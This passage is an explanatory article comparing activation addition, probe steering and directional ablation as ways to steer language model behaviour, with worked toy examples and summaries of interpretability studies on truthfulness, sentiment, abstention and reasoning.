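# Activation addition, probe steering and directional ablation compared as ways to control language model behaviour

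## Editing a model's activations to change its behaviour

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change what a language model writes by altering its activations partway through the computation. Activations are intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each piece of text, whereas its weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input text, while steering changes neither. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so someone who has only a chat window cannot use it.

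Three such edits are common. Activation addition adds the difference between the average activations of two classes of text. Probe steering adds the weights of a small classifier that distinguishes the two classes. Directional ablation removes the component of the activations along one direction.

### The residual stream and its directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, keeping one vector (a list of numbers) per token. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, that vector has 1,600 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this vector, called the residual stream, builds up. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token in training. Each layer takes the current vector as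 input and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

Steering relies on each layer adding its output to a running sum. A vector added at layer 14 reaches the later layers as part of that sum, just as the output of layer 13 does, and it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Describing an edit therefore means giving the layer and token positions where it applies, as well as the change itself. Below, h denotes the activation at one layer and one token position.

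The single entries of h have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, and the model would behave exactly as before, as Elhage and colleagues point out. So there is no reason to expect that entry number 812, say, tracks friendliness. Researchers look for directions instead. A direction v is a vector of length 1 that combines many entries in fixed proportions and that they take to stand for a concept or behaviour. How far an activation lies along it is the coordinate

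v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d,

where d is the number of entries. That concepts correspond to directions at all is an assumption, which the field calls the linear representation hypothesis. For some concepts the evidence is good. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction, positive at one end and negative at the other, captures most of what several models represent about sentiment.

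### Estimating a direction from friendly and hostile replies

Suppose a company wants its support model to answer in a friendlier tone. Its engineers first need a contrast set, which consists of one group of texts that shows the behaviour and another that doesn't. They might collect 200 friendly and 200 hostile replies to the same customer questions. The questions should match, because if the friendly replies were about holidays and the hostile ones about unpaid invoices, the comparison would pick up topic as well as tone. The engineers then run the model on every reply and save h at a chosen layer, often at the last token.

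One way to get a vector from the saved activations is to take the mean difference, which is the average of the friendly activations minus the average of the hostile ones.

Δμ = μ_friendly − μ_hostile

Dividing Δμ by its own length gives a unit vector v.

The other way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score w·h + b and converts it into a probability that the reply is friendly. Training adjusts the weight vector w and the constant b until friendly replies get probabilities near 1 and hostile ones near 0. If the labels are grades instead of two classes, a linear regression replaces the classifier. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) trains regression probes on scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

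In a toy model with only two entries per activation, the activations average (4, 3) for friendly replies and (1, −1) for hostile ones. The difference is Δμ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). The friendly average has coordinate 4.8 along v and the hostile average has coordinate −0.2. A new, half-written reply has activation h = (2, 1), so its coordinate along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A probe trained on the same replies has weights w = (2, 0), so it uses only the first entry.

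### The three edits

Activation addition replaces h with h + αΔμ, where α sets the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation toward friendly, a negative α pushes it toward hostile, and a larger magnitude pushes it further. For a given α, the method adds the same vector to every activation, regardless of the activation's original value.

Probe steering performs the same operation as activation addition with a different vector, replacing h with **h + αw**. *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), gives both methods the same formula. Probe steering uses w because adding it raises the probe's friendliness score more than adding any other vector of the same size. A higher score does not guarantee that the model will write a friendlier reply.

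Directional ablation replaces h with **h − (v·h)v**, which subtracts the activation's component along v. Because v has length 1, v·v = 1, and the new coordinate along v is v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0. The size of the change depends on the activation's original coordinate, so there is no α to set. An activation with a coordinate of 10 moves ten times as far as one with a coordinate of 1, and one already at zero does not move.

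Applied to the half-written reply, the edits give these results:

| Edit | Formula | h = (2, 1) becomes | Coordinate along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition, α = 1 | h + αΔμ | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Activation addition, α = −1 | h + αΔμ | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| Probe steering, α = 1 | h + αw | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Probe steering, α = −1 | h + αw | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Directional ablation | h − (v·h)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

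### Scoring a direction and scoring replies

A direction can serve to detect a concept or to change a behaviour, and the two uses need different measures.

Detection is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen friendly reply scores higher than a randomly chosen hostile one. With ten replies of each kind there are 100 such pairs, and if the friendly reply scores higher in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling w doesn't change it, though it doubles the push in probe steering. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee good steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the direction that detected the concept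 best was never the one that steered it best.

To test whether an edit changed behaviour, researchers generate replies with and without it and have a judge model, a second language model with written scoring instructions, grade them. The grading scales vary. Wu and colleagues ask the judge to grade each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, how well it answers the instruction, and how fluent it is. They combine the three grades using the harmonic mean, which a single low grade reduces sharply. For example, if the concept is warmth, a warm, fluent reply that ignores a customer's question would get 2, 0 and 2, which gives an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0.

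Neither measure covers the side effect, which is how much the edit changes the model's output on text unrelated to tone. Sadeghi and Becker estimate it by running the model on neutral sentences with and without the edit. They compare the next-token probabilities from the two runs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence is zero when the edit does not change the predictions.

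### Where the methods came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in the 2023 paper *Activation Addition*, using a single pair of prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it continued a different prompt. This required no labelled data or training. The method could change topics as well as moods. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of continuations of a neutral opening contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

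A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. Later that year, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the activation differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They added the mean difference at every token position after the user's prompt, with positive and negative multipliers, and had GPT-4 rate open-ended replies from 1 to 10. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The conference version (2024) lists Panickssery as Rimsky, and later work cites the paper under both names.

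Probe steering developed less directly. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B's answers more truthful. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, the component of a layer that moves information between tokens. Many of these probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues edited only the heads whose probes scored highest, changing each head's output before it joined the residual stream. They tried two vectors for the edit, the probe's weights (w) and the difference between the class means, and kept the second because it worked better. Their final method therefore used the probes only to choose which heads to edit. In later comparisons, "probe steering" means adding w, the vector they decided against, to the residual stream.

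Tigges and colleagues used directional ablation, under that name, in their 2023 work on sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. The technique became widely known through *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of how chat models decline requests.

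### Two meanings of "the same direction"

Papers comparing these methods often describe them as acting on "the same direction". The phrase has two meanings, and a reader who assumes the wrong one can misread the comparison.

Activation addition and directional ablation can use the same vector. Engineers compute the difference in mean activations, Δμ, once. In one experiment they add it to the activations, and in another they scale it to length 1 and project it out. If addition then makes the replies friendlier and ablation does nothing, the cause must be the operation, or its strength and location, since both experiments used the same vector.

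The direction for a single concept can also be estimated in more than one way. Δμ and w both come from the friendly and hostile replies, and either can be called the "friendliness direction", but they may not point the same way. In the toy model, Δμ = (3, 4) and w = (2, 0). How much real estimates differ depends on the case. Tigges and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, the similarity between the mean difference and a logistic probe reached 0.99. When the directions differ widely, two methods can perform the same operation and get different results.

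Activation addition and probe steering apply the same operation with different vectors. Directional ablation applies a different operation, but it can use the same vector as activation addition. If probe steering and directional ablation are compared using different vectors, any difference in their results has at least two possible causes, the vector and the operation, which the comparison alone cannot separate.

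*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of side effects, has separate, interchangeable software components for making a direction and applying it. Of its five methods, one ablates a mean difference and another adds one. The two methods use different vectors, because the term "mean difference" specifies the calculation but not the contrast set. The first computes its averages from ordinary prompts and the second from multiple-choice questions.

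The ambiguity affects a result in Sheta's 2026 paper *Not Neurotic Enough!*, which tested all three methods on the Big Five personality traits in small Llama models. Only activation addition reliably raised and lowered every trait, although the methods shared what Sheta calls "the same geometric direction". This raises the question of why the other two methods did not do the same.

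## Choosing the direction from class means or from a probe

Activation addition and probe steering differ only in the vector they add. Both vectors come from the same friendly and hostile replies, so the difference between them needs an explanation.

### Spread within each class

The mean difference uses only the two class averages. Friendly replies also differ from one another in length, subject and vocabulary, so their activations scatter around the friendly average. The within-class covariance matrix Σ measures this scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activation, and its other cells measure how strongly two entries rise and fall together. Σ is the average of the covariance matrices for the friendly and the hostile replies, weighted by the number of replies in each class. For any vector w, the score w·h has variance wᵀΣw within a class.

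Take another toy model with two entries per activation:

Σ = diag(100, 1), Δμ = (4, 1).

The first entry has a variance of 100, so its standard deviation is 10, while the gap between the class averages is only 4. Perhaps this entry mostly tracks the length of the reply, and friendly replies run slightly longer. The second entry has a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 1. This gap is smaller, but it is larger relative to the spread, so the second entry is the better indicator of the class.

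A good detector produces scores whose class averages lie many standard deviations apart. The quantity to maximise is therefore

d(w) = (w·Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw).

To find the best w, rescale the entries so that they all scatter equally. Dividing the first entry by 10 and the second by 1 turns the mean difference into (0.4, 1). Since the scatter is now the same in every direction, no direction separates the classes better than the rescaled difference itself. A weight of 0.4 on the rescaled first entry is a weight of 0.4/10 = 0.04 on the original one, so w = (0.04, 1). The general derivation follows the same steps. Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns d(w) into u·(Σ^(−1/2)Δμ) divided by the length of u, which is largest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. Converting back gives the Fisher discriminant,

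w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

When Σ is diagonal, the formula simply divides each entry of Δμ by that entry's variance.

Along this discriminant w, the class averages lie 1.08 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.42 along Δμ. If the scores are normally distributed, these separations correspond to AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.62. But the cosine between w and Δμ is only 0.28, so a push of length 1 along w moves the activation 0.28 along Δμ and 0.96 at right angles to it. The choice of vector also matters for directional ablation, because projecting out w removes a different component of the activation than projecting out Δμ.

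The two vectors point in the same direction when the scatter is equal in all directions, or when Δμ lies along one of the main axes of the scatter. Close agreement is therefore possible, such as the cosine of 0.99 that Tigges and colleagues measured in a small GPT-2 model, but it isn't guaranteed.

Most people train a probe by logistic regression, without computing Σ. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression gives the Fisher direction. But with a real contrast set of 400 replies and 4,096 entries per activation, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, and the trained weights then depend on how strongly training penalizes large weights. Sadeghi and Becker note that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the probe approaches the direction with the widest margin between the closest examples of the two classes,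 which need not be the Fisher direction.

### A probe is a filter

Neuroscientists met this problem before language model researchers did. They trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and were tempted to read a large weight as a sign that the mental process takes place at that sensor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern describes how the data change when the signal changes. A classifier's weights are a filter, and multiplying them by Σ_h, the covariance of all the data with both classes pooled, gives the corresponding pattern.

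With equal numbers of friendly and hostile replies, the toy model has

Σ_h = Σ + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ, which has rows (104, 1) and (1, 1.25).

Multiplying by w = (0.04, 1) gives (5.16, 1.29), which is 1.29 × (4, 1). So the Fisher discriminant's pattern is the mean difference, up to scale. This holds for any invertible Σ and any Δμ.

A filter can differ greatly from its pattern when it has to cancel noise. Suppose one entry of the activation equals friendliness plus reply length, another equals reply length alone, and friendly and hostile replies have the same average length. The best detector of friendliness has weights (1, −1), which subtract out the length, while the mean difference is proportional to (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to an activation would lower the second entry, even though that entry is no lower on average for the friendly replies in the contrast set. Someone editing an activation is in a similar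 position to the surgeon Haufe and colleagues mention, who has to know where a function originates before deciding where to remove brain tissue.

### What the later layers compute from the activation

None of this proves that Δμ steers better. The effect of steering depends on how the later layers respond to the changed activation. Suppose they compute friendliness from the activation h as approximately β·h plus a constant, for some unknown vector β. Adding a vector u to h then changes the result by β·u, so the best u of a given length points along β. If β happened to equal the probe's weights, those weights would be the best steering vector.

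In a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Nora Belrose examined the case where β is unknown. She assumes only that β·h, plus a constant, predicts the labels better than a constant alone. β·Δμ must then be positive. Otherwise friendly replies would score no higher on average than hostile ones, and a single constant would predict the labels at least as well. She splits β into a part along Δμ and a part at right angles to it. The assumption fixes the sign of the first part but doesn't constrain the second. The effect of a push along Δμ depends only on the first part. The effect of a push in any other direction also depends on the second, which for some permissible β is large enough to reverse it. Among pushes of equal length, the mean difference therefore gives the best worst-case effect.

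In the toy model, β = (1, −2) meets the assumption, given a suitable scale and constant, because β·Δμ = 4 − 2 = 2. A unit push along Δμ raises the model's friendliness by 0.49, while a unit push along w lowers it by 1.96. With β = (0, 1), both pushes raise friendliness, and the probe's is four times as strong (1.0 against 0.24). The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, and it covers only models whose later layers read the concept linearly. Experiments are needed to find out how often this guarantee makes a difference in practice.

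Early experiments mostly favoured the mean difference. Li and colleagues tried both vectors in 2023 and kept the mean difference. That year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that it could steer better than a trained probe. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, showed the sharpest contrast between detection and steering, because the two vectors detected concepts about equally well but had different effects when added to the model. All of these studies compared two fixed vectors at a chosen strength, so they could not show whether a vector in between would work better, or whether the more effective one had simply disturbed the model more.

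### A family of directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker designed their study around those two gaps. They replaced the choice between w and Δμ by a continuous family,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that one adds to every variance before dividing. A small λ gives something close to the Fisher discriminant. A large λ makes the variances nearly equal, so that dividing by them barely changes the proportions of Δμ. In the toy model, λ = 1,000 turns the variances 100 and 1 into 1,100 and 1,001, and the resulting direction is close to (4, 1) again. The study gives λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, because raw values can't be compared between models.

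Sadeghi and Becker edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used labelled true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 labelled Yelp reviews. They estimated the directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half, measuring detection by AUROC. They measured steering for truthfulness by the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they appended "Overall, the experience was" to the opening of a review and measured the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

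They then compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They steered with each direction at six strengths, recorded the divergence at each, and interpolated the steering effect at a fixed divergence budget. The budget was the divergence that Δμ causes when the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation (a hundredth in Gemma, whose activations at that layer are far longer). Directions that disturb neutral text more were therefore added at a lower strength. The budgets were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. At anything from a quarter of the budget to four times the budget, the best steering direction was still not the best probe.

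Detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept. The mean difference, Δμ, had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. In the most extreme case, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, hardly better than guessing, but steering along it still shifted the answers more than steering along the best probe.

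How much the choice mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the effect of Δμ, and no direction in the family clearly beat Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction chosen on one part of the test data had a 27 to 56% larger effect than Δμ on another part.

Part of the difference arose because the probes and steering used different texts. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe received the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on a prompt made of the first 24 words and the added phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt contained an instruction that the probe texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker repeated everything with matching texts. The table gives steering effects relative to that of Δμ, which is set to 1.

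| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Selected direction, original texts | Selected direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
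| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment results look much more like the truthfulness results. The direction at λ = τ drops to between 22 and 54% of the effect of Δμ, and an intermediate direction keeps its advantage only in Qwen. Gemma's truthfulness result moves the opposite way, mainly because removing the instruction cut the effect of Δμ by two thirds, leaving the ratios with a small denominator. In all six combinations, with or without matched texts, steering still peaked nearer to Δμ than detection did.

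Sadeghi and Becker tested ten layers in each model for both concepts, and the same ordering held in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was layer 4 of Llama for truthfulness, where Δμ did not steer at all. A good AUROC was also a poor predictor of steering. Between layers 14 and 28 of Llama, the best AUROC for truthfulness fell only from 0.960 to 0.937, while the effect of pushing along Δμ fell from 0.333 to 0.011.

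The geometry of the toy model explains most of this. If only the component of the push along Δμ affects behaviour, a direction's predicted effect is its cosine with Δμ times the strength the budget allows. At the probe end of the family, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, close to the 0.28 in the example. Probe directions disturb neutral text less for their length, so the budget allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this isn't enough to make up for their low cosines. The predicted peak of the steering curve was in the right place in all six combinations. The predicted effect was too low for the intermediate sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen, and throughout for Gemma, so a component at right angles to Δμ must also affect behaviour in those cases.

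A shift in the log-likelihood margin may not change the model's answer, and 200 neutral sentences test only a small part of what an edit might damage. The "probe" is a discriminant computed by formula, so the percentages don't directly apply to a probe trained by logistic regression.

### Letting the probe decide when to steer

A direction that detects well but steers poorly can still help decide which inputs to edit. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with abstention, where the model replies "I don't know". They asked the three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and collected six answers to each. Their steering vector was the mean activation for questions with no correct answers minus the mean for questions with at least one.

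Adding Δμ turned many uncertain errors, wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, into abstentions. The abstention rate on these errors rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while a random vector with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. On confident errors, which the model repeated nearly every time, adding Δμ raised the rate by 2 to 5 points. The probe also worked fairly well as a steering vector for this concept. It was as strong as Δμ in Gemma, almost as strong in Qwen, and weaker in Llama (32 points against 44).

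The vector also made the models decline questions that they would have answered correctly, 7% of them in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used the probe to select which questions to steer on, still with Δμ. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the gain on uncertain errors and lost only 29% as many correct answers as steering on every question. In Llama, it also cut the loss of correct answers to a third, but kept only 65% of the gain. Gemma had lost almost no correct answers to begin with. A much simpler rule, steering whenever the model's probabilities for its first answer word are widely spread, did better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen. Using a detector to decide when to apply the steering vector is sensible, but the detector doesn't have to be a probe on the activations.

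The two kinds of vector also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activation spaces of the three models on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from the old model to the new one applies to it directly. Because a probe scores activations, using it in the new model requires mapping that model's activations back into the old model's space, which is equivalent to multiplying w by the transpose of the reverse map. Probes transferred this way kept 81 to 91% of the new model's own above-chance AUROC. Mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in all twelve tests they steered worse when transferred with the probe method instead. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because an AUROC near its maximum hides losses.

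### Training a probe without a penalty

The Fisher formula divides by variance, and that becomes a hazard when some variances are tiny. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out what happens in a regression probe, which predicts a number instead of a class. They describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the coordinates don't correlate with one another. In these terms each direction gets its weight independently of the others:

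weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the training data, σ² is the variance of the coordinate, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary least squares and positive in ridge regression.

In a hypothetical dataset of 8,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1. Dividing by its variance of 4 gives a weight of 0.25 without a penalty. Another direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the target, but chance gives it a covariance of about 0.01/√8,000, or 0.00011. Dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, more than four times that of the first direction. A penalty of 10,000 adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to both variances,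 which reduces the useful weight to 0.19 and the spurious one to 0.0001.

A residual stream with thousands of entries has many such quiet directions. Emneby and colleagues looked for them in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" about people born in the twentieth century. The probes predicted the birth year from the activation at the end of the name. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within the range expected from chance.

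To test a direction, the researchers took two people, replaced the first person's coordinate along that direction with the second person's, and checked whether the model's expected decade of birth moved to that of the second person. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this sets the coordinate to a value copied from a real example, but it still shows whether the model uses the direction. The intervention loss is the mean squared error of the decade after the swap. For comparison with the probes, the researchers also trained a direction on the outcome of the swaps themselves, using Distributed Alignment Search.

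| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe that predicted birth year most accurately gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as with no edit, so the model doesn't use that probe's direction. The ridge probe was less accurate, but editing along its direction roughly halved the loss. The ridge probe also largely ignored the component with the most variance, so these results don't support choosing the direction with the largest variance.

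The usual check, testing the probe on new data, would have exposed the problem here. When Emneby and colleagues trained on 80% of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on the remaining 20%, while the ridge probe's hardly changed. The same check would not have exposed the problem in their other model, a small transformer that predicts sequences from an artificial random process. The unpenalised probe read the hidden state ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on unseen sequences, but steering with it had almost no effect.

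Someone training a probe for steering should train several with different penalties, steer with each, and keep the one that changes behaviour most with acceptable side effects. Accuracy is the wrong criterion for choosing the penalty. The search should cover both smaller and larger penalties, because the loss in the birth-year experiment fell and then rose again as the penalty λ grew. It should also use separate data for choosing and testing, which the birth-year experiment did not.

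The evidence so far covers regression probes on one language model and one toy model, and Emneby and colleagues leave logistic probes, the more common kind, to future work. With two classes, such as hostile replies labelled 0 and friendly replies labelled 1, ridge regression probes at different penalties form exactly the family w_λ that Sadeghi and Becker studied, which approaches the mean difference Δμ as the penalty increases. A heavily penalised ridge probe is therefore nearly the same vector as Δμ, and steering with it amounts to activation addition. Two papers on "probe steering" may have tested quite different vectors if they used different penalties, so it helps to check that setting before comparing them.

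### When no choice of direction helps

Sometimes no vector steers a concept even though the concept is easy to detect. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can be pushed toward correct reasoning. They trained a small transformer, with 3 million parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle they call ChainSearch. The model has to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and going back when a path fails. It solved 71% of the puzzles. A computer can check every intermediate state, so the researchers knew at each step whether the target was still reachable.

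Linear probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be correct. Their predictions were better than chance early in the written search and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then built three kinds of steering vector at many places in the model, including the attention heads and the residual stream. The first was a probe's weights, the second was the difference between the mean activations of correct and incorrect attempts, and the third was optimised by gradient descent to make the correct final answer more likely.

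None of the steering vectors helped consistently in tests on 256 new puzzles, each solved once with and once without steering. Adding the mean difference at a set of attention heads corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4. The optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering with probe weights at all 22 available heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. At the model's usual success rate, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Reversing the sign of the mean difference did not reliably reverse its effect, although it should have if the vector lay along an axis from wrong to right. The main effect of steering at every step was to spoil more answers. The vectors did change how long the model searched and how often it backtracked.

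The covariance argument can't explain this result. It predicts that Δμ will do better than w, but here a vector chosen for its effect on the answer did no better than either. A likely reason is that a fixed vector adds the same thing every time, while each puzzle needs different calculations. Making the tone friendlier, by contrast, takes much the same change in every reply. The PopQA experiment supports this explanation, because steering toward "unknown" changed whether the models answered but hardly ever led them to the right fact.

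The study leaves some room for doubt because the model is tiny and a test on 256 puzzles could miss a small benefit. The researchers compared steering strengths on as few as 16 puzzles. The optimisation also kept the written search fixed and rewarded only the final answer, so it never trained a vector to improve the search. Even so, when a mean difference and a well-penalised probe both fail to change a behaviour, trying a third way of estimating the direction is probably not the best use of time.

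## What adding, removing and setting do along one direction

Once the engineers have chosen a vector and scaled it to length 1, they still have to decide what to do with it. They can add v, project it out, or use it to set the activation to a chosen value. None of these edits touches the part of the activation at right angles to v. They differ only in what they do to the coordinate c = v·h. An edit that changes the coordinate from c to c′ turns the activation h into

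h′ = h + (c′ − c)v,

so a rule for getting c′ from c describes the whole operation. In this section α multiplies the unit vector v, which puts it in the same units as c. If Δμ = (3, 4), for example, adding Δμ once corresponds to α = 5.

### Addition shifts every input equally

Activation addition adds αv to the activations, which changes the coordinate along v from c to c′ = c + α. The sign of α sets the direction of the shift, and its magnitude sets the size. Every input shifts by the same amount, so differences between inputs stay the same. If one reply scores 3 units higher than another along a friendliness direction, it still scores 3 units higher after the edit. Subtracting αv would restore the original activations exactly.

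The drawback of addition is that it moves friendly replies as far as hostile ones, so the same α can produce different amounts of the behaviour in response to different prompts. Suppose the friendly replies average c = 9 and the hostile ones c = 5. With α = 4, a typical hostile reply moves to 9, the friendly average, while a typical friendly reply moves to 13. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, count this among the method's main limitations.

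Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give a condition under which an equal shift is the right edit. They look for the map that turns the distribution of one class into that of the other while moving the activations as little as possible. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, that map simply adds Δμ to everything. If the spreads differ, it must also stretch or squeeze. For a single coordinate it is

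c′ = m_f + (s_f / s_h)(c − m_h),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the friendly (f) and hostile (h) replies. With hostile replies at 5 ± 2 and friendly ones at 9 ± 1, a hostile reply that happens to have c = 9 should go to 11. Addition sends it to 13, four standard deviations above the friendly average.

### Ablation has no sign

Directional ablation gives c′ = 0, so a reply at 6 moves down by 6 and a reply at −2 moves up by 2. Ablation has no α, so the engineers cannot reverse the edit by changing α's sign.

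Flipping the vector doesn't reverse it either. The component that ablation subtracts, (v·h)v, equals vvᵀh, where vvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i v_j. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write ablation in this form next to the formula for addition. Every entry of the matrix is a product of two entries of v, so replacing v by −v changes two signs at once and they cancel:

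(−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ, and therefore h − (−v)(−v)ᵀh = h − vvᵀh.

Ablation subtracts the same vector whether it uses v or −v. For the half-written reply h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate along v is 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The coordinate along −v is −2, so ablation subtracts −2 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is also (1.2, 1.6).

Ablating the friendliness direction (friendly minus hostile) and ablating the hostility direction (hostile minus friendly) therefore give the same model. If that model is less friendly than the original, reversing the direction will not make it friendlier. In Sheta's comparison, ablating one fixed vector at one fixed place could not have both raised and lowered a trait, however good the vector was. In their benchmark, Siu and colleagues try whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 for each method that adds a vector, but ablation has no coefficient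 to vary.

The strength of ablation can be adjusted by subtracting s times the component, so that c′ = (1 − s)c. Setting s = 0.5 halves the coordinate, and s = −1 doubles it. The same s can still move different replies in opposite directions. Doubling moves a reply at 2 to 4 and a reply at −2 to −4, which exaggerates the tendency each reply already had.

Forgetting to scale the vector to length 1 only makes addition stronger, but it makes ablation remove the wrong amount. With the unscaled Δμ = (3, 4), ablation subtracts 25 times the correct amount, because the vector's length of 5 enters the formula twice. The half-written reply then ends up with a coordinate of −48 instead of 0.

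### Where zero lies relative to the two classes

The way v is estimated doesn't guarantee that a coordinate of zero means the behaviour is absent, though the word "ablation" suggests it does. The mean difference Δμ measures how far apart the two classes are but not where they lie, so the three cases below have the same Δμ, with a gap of 4 between the class means.

| Friendly mean | Hostile mean | Friendly replies move by | Hostile replies move by | Position of zero |
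|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | −9 | −5 | 5 below the hostile mean |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | +3 | Between the means |
| −5 | −9 | +5 | +9 | 5 above the friendly mean |

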